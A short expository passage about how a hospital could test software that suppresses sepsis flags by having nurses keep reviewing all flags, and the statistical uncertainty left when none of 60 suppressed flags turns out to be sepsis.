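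The same task can also be wasteful on most days and important on a few. Reading the notes of 20 patients may change the care of only one. A hospital that wants to automate the reading could first run the new software while nurses continue to review every flag, including those the software would have suppressed. If the nurses found no sepsis among 60 suppressed flags, the true rate of sepsis among such flags could still be as high as about 6%. The hospital would then have to decide whether that was low enough or whether the nurses should keep reading for another few months.
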